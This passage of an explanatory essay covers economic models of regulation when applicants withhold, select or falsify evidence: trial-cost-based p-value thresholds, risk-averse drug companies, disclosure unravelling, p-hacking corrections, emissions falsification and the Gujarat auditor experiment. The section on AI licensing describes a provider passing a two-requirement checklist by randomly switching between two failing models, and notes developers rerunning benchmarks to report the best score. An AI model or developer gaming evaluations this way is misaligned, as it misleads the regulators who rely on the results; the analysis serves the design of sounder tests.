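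Each p-value threshold has a corresponding participation threshold, the lowest effectiveness at which applying is profitable. Companies with more effective drugs apply, and the rest do not. Raising the p-value threshold makes the test easier to pass and so lowers the participation threshold. At what Hossain and colleagues call the critical p-value, the participation threshold equals the effectiveness of the existing treatment.

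If the regulator sets the threshold below the critical p-value, only companies with drugs better than the existing treatment apply. Making the test stricter then prevents no bad approvals, and more good drugs are rejected or never submitted. Above the critical p-value, every company with a better drug applies, but so do some with worse ones. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical p-value. How far above it the regulator should go depends on how harmful each type of error is and how many drugs of each quality exist. If approving a worse drug is much more harmful than rejecting a better one, the best threshold may be close to the critical p-value.

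The critical p-value is another version of C/R. A drug exactly as good as existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the p-value threshold, however many patients enrol. Its company would therefore run the smallest trial allowed. The critical p-value is the total cost of that trial divided by R.

Hossain and colleagues also show that when a regulator relaxes a strict test, the share of good applicants it refuses can go up even though more good drugs reach patients. This can happen when most good drugs are only slightly better than existing treatment. Many of these drugs enter trials for the first time after the test is relaxed, and they often fail because their advantage is small. A regulator that looked only at its applicants might wrongly conclude that relaxing the test had been a mistake.

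To see what the critical p-value might be in practice, Hossain and colleagues collected rough public figures on three types of drug. The median fixed cost was about $650 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for cardiovascular drugs and $886 million for vaccines. Each trial participant added about $130,000 for cancer and cardiovascular drugs and $50,000 for vaccines. Median revenue was about $3.5 billion for cardiovascular drugs, while cancer drugs may bring in $10 to $15 billion over their lifetime.

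They find that the usual threshold of 0.05 is about right for a drug with the median revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that earns around $5 billion, the critical p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.05 keeps out some effective drugs without preventing any misses. They conclude that a government that wants lower drug prices should accept weaker evidence, because otherwise companies with cheap but effective drugs will not apply. The threshold would then be too lenient for a drug that could earn $25 billion, but they argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn so much, since doctors and regulators would usually discover that it didn't work.

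This conclusion depends heavily on which costs belong in C. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, so C is $650 million, R is $5 billion, and C/R is 13%. But a company may find out that its drug is useless only after it has spent most of that money. It will then compare R with what it still has to spend. If that is $50 million for a trial, as Bates and colleagues assume, C/R is 1%. The 13% figure applies to a company that knows before development starts that its drug won't work, which is probably rare. The FDA also usually expects two successful trials, so its actual standard is much stricter than a single test at 0.05.

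### Applicants who are unsure or cautious

Most companies don't know whether their drug works before they test it. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study applicants that have only a private estimate. Let q be the probability, in the company's own view, that its drug is ineffective. A company that cares only about expected profit applies if

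q × α × R + (1 − q) × power × R ≥ C.

Solving for q gives the most doubtful company that would still apply:

q ≤ (power × R − C) / ((power − α) × R).

The regulator can therefore infer something about a company's own estimate from its decision to apply, but possibly not much. In the example with a $10 million trial and a $100 million gain, the limit on q is 70/75, or about 93%. A company certain that its drug is useless does not apply, but one that is 93% sure still does. If every applicant were at this limit, 47% of approved drugs would not work.

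Shi and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. The share of approvals that are wrong can't exceed

(α × R / C) × (the limit on q),

and is therefore always below α × R / C when α is less than C/R. A regulator that wants at most 10% of approvals to be wrong can simply set α at a tenth of C/R. In the example this means a 1% test instead of a 5% one. The price is the same as before, because only 56% of effective drugs would pass a trial of the same size.

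One of their illustrations shows how suddenly doubtful companies can start applying. A trial costs 10 and approval is worth 25, so C/R is 40%. One in ten companies thinks its product has a 30% chance of being ineffective, and the others put the chance at 80%. No company applies until α reaches about 16%, when the more confident ones do. The rest follow at about 32%, still well below C/R, and the share of approvals that are wrong jumps from about 16% to about 58%.

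Such a high share of wrong approvals matters only if they do enough harm. Tetenov shows that, under further assumptions about the data and the company's gain, a test at C/R still deters every uncertain applicant whose proposal would do more harm than good on average. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues count all wrong approvals equally, while Tetenov weighs their harm against the benefit of the good ones. A regulator could accept many useless but harmless drugs for the sake of a few valuable ones, but not the same proportion of dangerous products.

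Companies may also dislike risk. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that most do to some degree, which means that they value a possible gain at less than its average. The condition for an unfit applicant to stay away keeps the same form, but with money replaced by its value to the company:

α ≤ (value lost if refused) / (difference in value between approval and refusal).

Consider a company with $50 million that can pay $10 million for a trial and gain $1 billion if its drug is approved. If it values every doubling of its wealth equally, a standard way to model caution, it will not submit a useless drug unless α is above 6.8%. A company with $10 billion and the same attitude to risk will submit one once α passes about 1.05%, almost the same as the 1% threshold for a company that is indifferent to risk.

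A regulator that sets α at C/R therefore deters cautious companies with unfit products too. Bates and colleagues note that this threshold may also deter some with fit products. If a drug is only slightly better than existing treatment and has a 5% chance of passing, applying brings an average profit of $40 million. The large company would apply, but the small one would not. If the regulator relaxed the test for everyone, large companies would submit useless drugs. It could relax the test for small companies only, but large ones might then set up small subsidiaries to apply on their behalf.

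### Several requirements at once

A drug trial usually tests one main claim, but an AI model may have to meet several requirements. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can deter every provider that breaks the requirements and still keep every provider that meets them. As in Bates and colleagues' scheme, a provider pays a fee C and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator sees only these results, not the model's inner workings.

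Each model has a distribution of evidence, meaning the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve both aims only if the set of non-compliant distributions includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Mixtures matter because a licence's expected value for a mixture is the average of its expected values for the parts. If the expected value is at most C for each of two non-compliant models, it is also at most C for any mixture of them. When such a mixture meets the requirements, the regulator has to turn away a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one.

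Even a two-item checklist can cause this problem. Suppose a model's error rate must be below 10% on each of two tasks.

| Model | Errors on task 1 | Errors on task 2 | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 14% | No |
| B | 14% | 2% | No |
| A or B at random for each case | 8% | 8% | Yes |

A provider with two models that each fail a different requirement can pass by switching between them at random, without improving either one. This produces the same evidence as an honest provider's single model that makes errors 8% of the time on both tasks. Each requirement would be enforceable on its own, since mixing two models that both make too many errors on task 1 gives a model that also makes too many. The problem arises when the requirements are combined, because a model is then non-compliant if it fails either one.

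The regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant. In this example, the two error rates would then have to add up to less than 10%. This rule would deter every provider it should, but would also turn away the honest provider with 8% error on both tasks, and even one with 6% on both. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a requirement that avoids this problem, such as a limit on a weighted average. But a model could then offset poor performance on one task with good performance on the other, which the checklist was meant to prevent.

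The proof treats the licence as a payment for one draw from the model's distribution of results, but a regulator with many independent results has more options. It could calculate one e-value for each requirement and base the licence on the smaller. A provider that fails either requirement would still expect a licence worth no more than its fee, because the smaller e-value can't average more than the e-value for the requirement it fails. For a model with 8% errors on both tasks, both e-values grow as results come in, so with enough tests the licence is worth more than the fee. The honest provider can then stay, but so can the one that switches between two failing models. If the regulator objects to the switching, it will need more than error rates to tell the two providers apart.

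Singh and colleagues' first experiment simulates a regulator that uses a test with three possible results. The regulator prohibits three distributions, each of which gives one result a probability of 30% and the other two 35% each. A provider picks at random among models with these distributions, so each result comes up a third of the time. A regulator that compares the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately grants the provider a licence, but one that also prohibits mixtures of them does not.

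Another experiment uses photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way, which often leads to this error, and a second with a method that protects against it. They set the fee at 15 and the maximum licence at 250. After 300 images used for preparation, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the ordinary model's never covered the fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator had built its set of prohibited distributions from the ordinary model, so it knew in advance what kind of failure to look for.

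The last experiment concerns fairness between two groups. The regulator allows a gap of up to 0.6 between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and it estimates the gap with a measure that tends to overstate it. This kept non-compliant providers out, but compliant ones took part only once their gap was down to about 0.45. In all three experiments, the researchers calculated what a provider would earn and assumed it would act accordingly. They also chose the fee and the maximum licence themselves, whereas for a real AI model a regulator would first have to work out C and R.

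## Evidence that is withheld or selected

An approval threshold applies only to the test results that reach the regulator, and the company, which sees them first, may be able to withhold some. If it can withhold results but can't forge them, economists call the results hard evidence. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) models hard evidence as messages that only some informants can send, so that sending one proves the informant belongs to that group. A company whose drug failed its trial has no record of a successful trial to send, but it can always send nothing.

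Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this restriction can be enough to elicit the whole truth. In the classification that Frechette (2017) uses, their models differ from Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk only in that the decision-maker can verify the message.

Suppose a trial measures a drug's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a health insurer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If the insurer paid 0.5, the overall average, to companies that showed nothing, every company with a result above 0.5 would show it. The silent companies would have an average quality of 0.25. Once the insurer cut the price it paid them to 0.25, every company with a result above 0.25 would show it too. The price for silent companies keeps halving until only a company with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.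 It gives the insurer every result without a fine, an audit or a legal duty to disclose.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The insurer must know that the company has a result, and the company must be unable to forge one. Disclosure must cost nothing. If it cost 0.1, perhaps because the trial record contains trade secrets, companies with results below 0.2 would stay silent. The insurer must also know that every company wants a higher price, since otherwise a company might stay silent about a good result. The insurer must understand the results and draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, and companies must expect it to do so. An insurer that charitably pays silent companies 0.5 cannot tell the drugs in the worse half apart.

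### Informants who may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that the decision-maker knows the informant has evidence. Some companies have not run a trial and can't prove that they haven't. A silent company may therefore have no results to report, so companies with bad results can stay silent without revealing that the results are bad.

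Let h be the probability that a company has a result, and let t be the cut-off below which it stays silent. A share 1 − h of companies have no result, and their drugs have an average quality of 0.5. A share h × t have a result below the cut-off, with an average of t/2. The insurer can't tell these two groups apart, so it pays both the same:

price of silence = [(1 − h) × 0.5 + h × t × t/2] / [(1 − h) + h × t].

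A company exactly at the cut-off must earn the same from silence as from disclosure, so the price of silence equals t. Substituting t and multiplying out gives

h × t² + 2 × (1 − h) × t − (1 − h) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − h) / (1 + √(1 − h)).

| Companies that have a result | Cut-off, and price of silence | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
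| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

A small doubt about whether evidence exists therefore lets companies conceal a good deal. Even when 99 companies in 100 have a result, the worst 9% of those results stay hidden. Companies that really have no result also lose, because their drugs are worth 0.5 on average but they receive only 0.240 if nine companies in ten have results.

The insurer could instead be a regulator that wants to approve drugs with a quality of at least 0.3. If half of companies have results and those with results below 0.3 stay silent, the silent companies' drugs have an average quality of 0.42. The regulator therefore approves them, and 15% of all companies win approval while hiding a result that would have led to refusal.

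Raising the approval threshold is a poor remedy. At 0.45, the regulator would start to refuse companies that show no results, since their average would be only 0.41. But it would also turn away 42.5% of all companies even though their drugs are good enough: 35% that had never run a trial and 7.5% that had shown results between 0.3 and 0.45. With a higher threshold, companies must show stronger evidence, but the regulator still can't tell a company with no evidence from one that is hiding it.

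A duty to test lets the regulator refuse silent companies and keep its threshold at 0.3, because if every company must run a trial, silence can only mean a bad result. The duty doesn't have to work perfectly. If one company in ten still has no result, silent companies have an average quality of about 0.24, which is below the threshold, so the regulator refuses them all. The only companies it wrongly refuses are the 7% that have a good enough drug but no result. The duty also makes companies pay for trials they might otherwise have skipped.

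The duty also requires a record of which trials took place, because otherwise a company could run a trial, dislike the result and deny having run it. A public register prevents this if each trial is entered before it starts. The regulator then knows that a registered trial should have produced a result, and it can treat a missing result as bad unless the company proves otherwise. In effect, registration raises h to nearly 1 for that trial and restores unravelling.

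A register without a duty to test could discourage testing. The regulator in this example would approve a drug it knew was untested, because the drug's expected quality is 0.5. A registered trial would carry a 30% chance of a result that led to refusal, so the company would prefer not to run one.

### The burden of proof

When nobody produces decisive evidence, the burden of proof determines who loses. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who sets the compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff and relies on what the two sides choose to submit. The arbitrator can verify the submissions but not how much each side knows, so the unravelling argument does not apply. Shin found equilibria in which the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule based only on a probability distribution over the facts in dispute.

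A simplified version with a yes-or-no verdict shows how silence counts under such a rule. Suppose the facts are equally likely to favour either side. The plaintiff can prove favourable facts 90% of the time, but the defendant can do so only 50% of the time. Each side stays silent about anything that would hurt it. Neither side will then submit anything in 10% of the cases where the plaintiff is right and 50% of the cases where the defendant is right. When both are silent, the odds are therefore 5 to 1 that the defendant is right. The arbitrator should find for the defendant, so the plaintiff in effect bears the burden of proof.

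The burden of proof falls on the plaintiff here because a plaintiff who is right is more likely to have proof than a defendant who is right. Even if the arbitrator had started with an 80% probability that the plaintiff was right, silence from both sides would lower it to 44%, too low for a preponderance of the evidence. The same reasoning supports making drug companies prove that their drugs work, since no one is better placed to produce the evidence.

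An opponent can also make unravelling unnecessary. Every document would help one side or the other, so if both had access to all the evidence, the side that a document helped would submit it. A company applying for approval usually faces no such opponent, so the regulator has to be sceptical itself.

### Choosing what to check

A decision-maker may have time to check only part of what an informant claims. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of a job applicant who has held two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire the applicant only if their average performance in the two jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. The applicant knows how well they performed in both jobs and wants the new one regardless.

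Suppose each performance is a number from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire when the two performances add up to at least 1. If the employer checks the first job without the applicant's input and hires when that performance is at least 1/2, it makes a mistake a quarter of the time. If it instead lets the applicant choose which job it checks and requires a performance of at least 2/3, it makes a mistake a sixth of the time.

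The threshold has to rise because the applicant will always point to the better job. With a threshold of z, the employer wrongly hires applicants who have one performance above z but a total below 1, with probability (1 − z)². It wrongly rejects applicants who have a total of at least 1 but neither performance above z, with probability (2z − 1)²/2. The sum is smallest at z = 2/3, where the probability of a wrong hire is 1/9 and that of a wrong rejection is 1/18. If the employer let the applicant choose but kept the threshold at 1/2, it would never wrongly reject anyone, but it would make as many mistakes overall as if it had ignored the applicant.

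Sometimes the employer should also choose at random what to check. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a request has three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves acceptance if at least two are good. The decision-maker can check only one. The best fixed rule is to accept the request if the informant can show that the first or second aspect is good, which leads to mistakes 25% of the time. The decision-maker can reduce this to about 19% by asking the informant to name two good aspects and checking one of them at random. An informant with only one good aspect must also name a bad one, which the check will expose half the time.

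### When commitment adds nothing

The employer does not need to commit in advance to the threshold of 2/3. Suppose an applicant proves a performance of 0.6 in one job. The employer would like to hire if the performance in the other job is at least 0.4, and with no further information the chance of that is 60%. But an applicant with a performance above 2/3 in the other job would have proven that one instead. The other performance must therefore lie between 0 and 2/3, which leaves only a 40% chance that it is at least 0.4, so the employer is right to reject the applicant. The chance of a good hire reaches 50% exactly when the proven performance is 2/3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in their model, the decision-maker always has an optimal rule that it would want to follow even without having promised to.

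*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) covers a broad class of situations in which an informant chooses which pieces of hard evidence to show a decision-maker. The informant always wants the highest reward, while the decision-maker wants the reward to match the informant's true value. The paper shows that, under natural conditions on the evidence, the outcome is the same whether the decision-maker commits to a reward policy in advance or decides after seeing the evidence.

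For example, suppose half of the companies in the insurer's problem have a result, and the insurer's loss is the square of the difference between the price it pays and the drug's quality. The insurer now promises in advance what price it will pay if a company discloses no result.

| Promised price for silence | Effect | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | More companies disclose, but untested drugs are underpaid | 0.066 |
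| 0.414 | Same as with no promise | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | Untested drugs get a fair price, but more companies hide results | 0.063 |

The insurer does not need to commit to a price in advance, because the best price it could promise is the one it would have set anyway. But a regulator that uses a costly trial to deter unfit applicants does need commitment.

The result of Hart and colleagues also assumes that informants disclose truthfully when hiding evidence would gain them nothing, and that the decision-maker takes an unexpected disclosure at face value, as *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) explains. Without such conditions, the same game can have several equilibria. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives another reason to expect the outcome that is best for the decision-maker, based on whether it survives when groups of informants can change their disclosures together.

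Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in *Mechanisms with Evidence* (2019), showed that commitment still adds nothing when informants may want opposite things, for example when one always wants a higher price and another always wants a lower one. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, showed that this result can fail when informants' preferences differ in other ways.

Hancart's counterexample is abstract, but it could describe a regulator deciding whether to refuse a drug, restrict it to hospitals or approve it fully. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the company and to the regulator.

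| | Refuse | Restrict | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a good drug | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Company with a harmful drug | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Regulator, if the drug is good | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Regulator, if the drug is harmful | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Only a company with a harmful drug has a document proving its drug's type. If the regulator makes no promise, it will refuse any drug it knows is harmful, so the company hides the document. When 40% of drugs are good, the regulator's best choice is then to restrict them all.

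Now suppose the regulator promises to restrict a drug, rather than refuse it, if the company hands over the document, and to refuse 30% of the other drugs at random and approve the rest. A company with a harmful drug gets 0.7 from handing over the document. Hiding it brings a 70% chance of approval, which is also worth 0.7, so the company has no reason to hide it. The regulator restricts harmful drugs, as before, but its average payoff from good drugs rises from 4 to 4.1. The regulator must be bound by its promises, because once it has seen who handed over a document, it would rather refuse all the harmful drugs and approve all the good ones.

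According to Hancart, commitment adds nothing when informants have a finite number of strategies and a small change in the rule never causes a sudden change in the decision-maker's payoff. If the insurer pays slightly more for silence, slightly more companies hide their results, but if the drug regulator refuses slightly less than 30% of undocumented drugs, every company with a harmful drug starts hiding its document.

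### The best of several tests

An informant can often decide what evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies informants who privately choose which tests to run and can therefore mislead through what they look for as well as what they show.

Suppose a company tests a useless drug ten times, with a 5% chance (α) of passing each time, and shows only its best result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the regulator would have to lower α for each test to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51%.

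How strongly a pass supports a drug depends on the tests that the company leaves out. If an effective drug passes a test 80% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time, a pass in a single test is 16 times as likely from an effective drug. If the regulator suspects that the company ran ten tests and showed only the best, the ratio falls to about 2.5, because an effective drug would almost certainly pass at least once and a useless one would do so 40% of the time. If the regulator learns that the other nine tests failed, the evidence is overwhelmingly against the drug, because one pass in ten is tens of thousands of times more likely from a useless drug than from an effective one.

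Repeated testing also undermines deterrence when extra tests are cheap. In the earlier example, a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. If the company can measure ten unrelated outcomes in the same patients and report whichever looks best, a useless drug brings in $40 million on average instead of $5 million. An α of 0.51% would restore the deterrent, but only if the company stopped at ten outcomes. With 21, a useless drug would have a 10.2% chance of passing, and submitting it would be profitable again.

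McCloskey and Michaillat (2026), in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, look for a significance threshold that accounts for p-hacking, which means repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. In their model, a researcher runs the same test on one new set of data after another and stops at the first significant result. The researcher may also have to stop at any time, for example because funding runs out.

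Let s be the chance that a single test gives a significant result when there is no real effect, and g the chance of completing an attempt before the deadline. After each failure, which has probability 1 − s, the researcher completes another attempt with probability g. The chance that a reported study ends with a false positive is therefore

s / (1 − g × (1 − s)).

If s is 5% and g is 80%, the chance is about 21%. To bring it down to an intended level α, the threshold for each test must be

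s = α × (1 − g) / (1 − α × g),

which is about 1% when α is 5%. McCloskey and Michaillat arrive at roughly this figure for medical research, where they recommend using one-fifth of the usual significance level. In a standard two-sided test, an estimate would then have to be 2.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

This correction makes false positives rarer, even though researchers repeat more under the stricter threshold. When there is no real effect, they start 4.8 attempts on average instead of 4.2. The correction already allows for these additional attempts, which is its advantage over a correction that assumes a fixed number of attempts.

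The result depends heavily on g. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, an earlier version of the paper, McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) estimate g from reviews that followed studies from the beginning. Of 4,563 approved medical studies with known outcomes, 14.4% never started and 23.5% either never started or stopped early, so g is between about 76% and 86%. For 249 social-science studies funded by the US National Science Foundation, g is between about 73% and 91%, depending on whether studies that nobody wrote up count as incomplete. These estimates assume that researchers abandoned their studies because of outside events, not because they disliked the results. McCloskey and Michaillat think this likely, partly because most of the medical studies that stopped early contained no analysis.

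| Chance of completing each attempt (g) | False positives with a 5% threshold | Threshold needed to keep them at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 34% | 0.52% |
| 99% | 84% | 0.05% |

As g approaches 100%, the required evidence grows without limit. This kind of correction is therefore least useful when repetition takes little time or money, as when an AI developer can rerun a benchmark many times and report the best score. McCloskey and Michaillat suggest stricter thresholds for research teams with more time, money or staff, because they can make more attempts. If the attempts reuse the same data, their results tend to be correlated, and the correction is usually stricter than necessary.

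A strong objection to the correction is that it penalizes honest informants. The next table compares a company that runs one test with a company that repeats the test until it passes or reaches the deadline, again with g at 80%. It assumes that an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% threshold, and that every test has the same number of patients.

| Threshold | Useless drug, one test | Useless drug, repeated tests | Effective drug, one test | Effective drug, repeated tests |
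|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 80% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 56% | 87% |

The stricter threshold lowers the chance of approval from 80% to 56% for a company that honestly runs a single test of an effective drug. A company that repeats its tests loses much less, so the advantage of repeating grows from 15 percentage points to 31. This gives honest companies a stronger reason to start repeating too. They could run a larger trial instead, but that would cost more.

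Registration lets the regulator correct for the number of tests each company ran. A company that registers one trial faces a threshold of 5%, and one that registers ten faces 0.51%. The regulator could still accept unregistered trials at 1%. A company with a useless drug would then have about a 5% chance of approval whether it registered a single trial or secretly repeated unregistered ones. An honest company that registered a single trial would keep its 80% chance.

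The register has to record which outcome counts as a pass. Otherwise, a company could register one trial, measure ten outcomes and choose the best. The company also has to register the trial before collecting its data. It could still run secret trials first and register only after one succeeds, but the registered trial would need new patients, so a useless drug would again have only a 5% chance of passing.

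## Evidence that is falsified

A public register makes it hard for a company to hide a trial, but it doesn't stop the company from altering the results. Unravelling depends on hard evidence, which nobody can forge, but in practice informants can falsify much of the evidence at some cost. Some carmakers, for example, have installed software that reduces a vehicle's emissions only during tests. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses this as its main example. The cost of falsifying may be the price of the technology, discomfort about lying, or the fines and damage to reputation if caught.

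Suppose a regulator approves a car if its measured emissions are at most 100 milligrams per kilometre. Approval is worth $20 million to the carmaker (R), and each milligram it takes off the reading without improving the car costs $1 million. A carmaker above the threshold falsifies if

R > cost per milligram × distance to the threshold.

Suppose a carmaker gains $20 million if its reading meets a threshold of 100 milligrams, and must spend $1 million for each milligram by which it falsifies the reading. It is then willing to move the reading by up to 20 milligrams. A carmaker at 101 would spend $1 million to pass, while one at 150 would have to spend $50 million, so only those within 20 milligrams of the threshold falsify.

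If true emissions are spread evenly between 60 and 160, 40% of cars are clean enough to pass without falsification. Another 20%, with emissions between 100 and 120, pass with falsified readings, so a third of the cars that pass are too dirty. The falsifiers all report exactly 100, because a lower figure would cost more and gain them nothing. A fifth of all readings are therefore bunched at the threshold, and none fall between 100 and 120.

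### A threshold stricter than the true standard

The regulator can prevent these misses by lowering the threshold to 80. A carmaker at 101 would now have to spend $21 million to gain $20 million, so it reports honestly and fails. Carmakers between 80 and 100 still falsify, and they all report 80. But their cars are clean enough, so the regulator approves every clean car and no dirty ones.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that, under certain conditions on the cost of falsifying, the best test must rely on it. A test that led every carmaker to report honestly would do worse, because the regulator would have to refuse a clean car with a reading of 100. If that reading were enough for approval, a carmaker at 101 would falsify its reading to 100.

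The regulator therefore makes the right decisions on the basis of false reports, but its records are inaccurate, since a car reported at 80 may really emit 95. Half of the makers of clean cars also spend an average of $10 million each on falsification. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, an informant can lose more than half of what it would have earned if the regulator had known the truth. Their model assumes that the product's true state is fixed. If a carmaker could clean up its car for less than it costs to falsify the reading, the stricter threshold would also lead to cleaner cars.

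When falsifying is cheaper, the regulator has to give up more. Suppose falsifying a reading costs $0.4 million per milligram, so carmakers are willing to move it by up to 50 milligrams. The regulator would need a threshold of 50 to deter every carmaker with a true reading above 100, but no car is that clean. The strictest threshold it can use is 60, and if it accepted only readings of 60, carmakers with true readings up to 110 would falsify to 60 and pass.

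The regulator can do better by giving these carmakers some chance of approval if they report honestly. The chance that makes falsification pointless is

1 − (cost of falsifying to the threshold) / R.

A carmaker at 105 would spend $18 million to reach 60, for a net gain of $2 million. A 10% chance of approval is worth the same, so the carmaker has no reason to falsify. Now only 1% of all cars are both dirty and approved, down from 10%. Makers of clean cars still falsify to 60 and are certain to pass.

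If falsifying costs only $0.2 million per milligram, almost every carmaker could profit by falsifying its reading down to 60. The regulator then has to make the best reading less valuable too. Suppose the regulator's gain from approving a clean car, or its loss from approving a dirty one, is proportional to the car's distance from the true standard. The regulator's best test then approves a reading of 60 only 80% of the time. This deters carmakers above 140 from falsifying without giving them any chance of approval, but a fifth of clean cars fail.

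| Cost of moving the reading by 1 milligram | Threshold | Chance of approval at the threshold | Clean cars approved | Dirty cars approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| $0.4 million | 60 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| $0.2 million | 60 | 80% | 80% | 13% |

If falsifying costs nothing, the test conveys no information and the regulator has to decide by default.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator must commit to the test but need not commit to following its result. If the regulator sees only "approve" or "reject", it is willing to follow the result, because cars that pass are on average worth approving and cars that fail are not. But a regulator that saw the readings would refuse any car with an honest reading of 105, and carmakers, expecting this, would go back to falsifying. The lottery therefore has to take place inside the test. A real regulator might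 find it hard to defend a test that passes some cars it has measured as too dirty.

### When the regulator can see the falsification

A regulator that can detect how much an informant falsifies can use a different kind of test. Suppose a company submits 100 batches of a product, of which 30 are good. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good batch and loses 1 from approving a bad one, and falsifying is free. With a pass-or-fail test, the company can pass off 30 bad batches as good. Half of the 60 passing batches are then bad, so the regulator is just willing to approve them but gains nothing overall.

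Now suppose the test has three grades. A good batch gets the middle grade a third of the time and otherwise the high grade. A bad batch gets the middle grade a seventh of the time and otherwise the low grade. If the company is honest, 20 good batches get the high grade, 10 good and 10 bad ones get the middle grade, and 60 bad ones get the low grade. The regulator is just willing to approve the middle grade, so it approves 40 batches and gains 20 out of a possible 30.

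If the company disguises even one bad batch as good, that batch becomes more likely to get the middle grade. Bad batches then outnumber good ones in the middle grade on average, so a regulator that sees the falsification refuses every batch with that grade. The company could disguise 30 bad batches and get 40 batches into the high grade, but it would also get 40 approvals by being honest. The regulator doesn't need to commit to punishing falsification, because refusing the middle grade is in its own interest.

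Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when products are either good or bad and companies can only make them look better, the best test of this kind uses a continuous range of grades. It gives the regulator at least half of what full information would be worth, even if falsifying is free. In their numerical analysis, three grades achieve at least 80% of the best test's value. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume perfect detection for these results, but suspect that the method would still help if detection were imperfect.

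### Approval rules and weaker reliance on data

*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary paper, extends this work to more general approval rules. Earlier theories of hard evidence assume that presenting a given document costs an informant either nothing or an infinite amount, but in this paper the cost can be anywhere in between. When the cost is proportional to the distance between the true and submitted scores, the best rule has the same form as in the car example. Unfit applicants submit their true scores, and fit ones submit the highest score whenever falsifying costs too little for the regulator to make perfect decisions.

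When the cost rises with the square of the distance, the best rule also leads some unfit applicants to falsify. In one example, quality is spread evenly between −2 and 1, and the regulator wants to approve applicants above 0. If the cost of falsifying is low enough, everyone above −1 exaggerates. Everyone above −1/3 submits the maximum score of 1, so the regulator can't tell slightly unfit applicants from fit ones.

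The regulator tolerates this because large exaggerations now cost disproportionately more than small ones. Claiming a score of 0.5 costs an applicant whose true score is 0 0.25 units and one whose true score is −0.5 1 unit, a difference of 0.75. Claiming a score of 1 costs the same applicants 1 unit and 2.25 units, a difference of 1.25. A higher target therefore separates better applicants from worse ones more effectively. With proportional costs, the difference would be the same for both targets.

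Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that when a decision is a matter of degree, the decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than they seem to deserve. The more the decision depends on the data, the more informants manipulate them and the less informative the data become.

Suppose an insurer pays more for drugs with higher quality scores. Companies differ in their ability to inflate their scores, and the insurer can't observe any one company's ability. Suppose quality and ability vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and each company inflates its score by its ability times the weight the insurer gives the score. An insurer that keeps adjusting the weight to fit the data will settle at about 0.68, with an average squared error of 0.32. If it commits to a weight of 0.59, companies inflate their scores less and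 the error falls to 0.29. But because the scores are then more reliable, the insurer would like to raise the weight to 0.74, and if companies expect it to do so, they will inflate their scores more.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits from auditors that the plants hire and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Plants under the usual system that reported a payment said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that auditors often made up readings instead of taking them.

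The sample was all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the reformed system for two years and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
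- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks were possible.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

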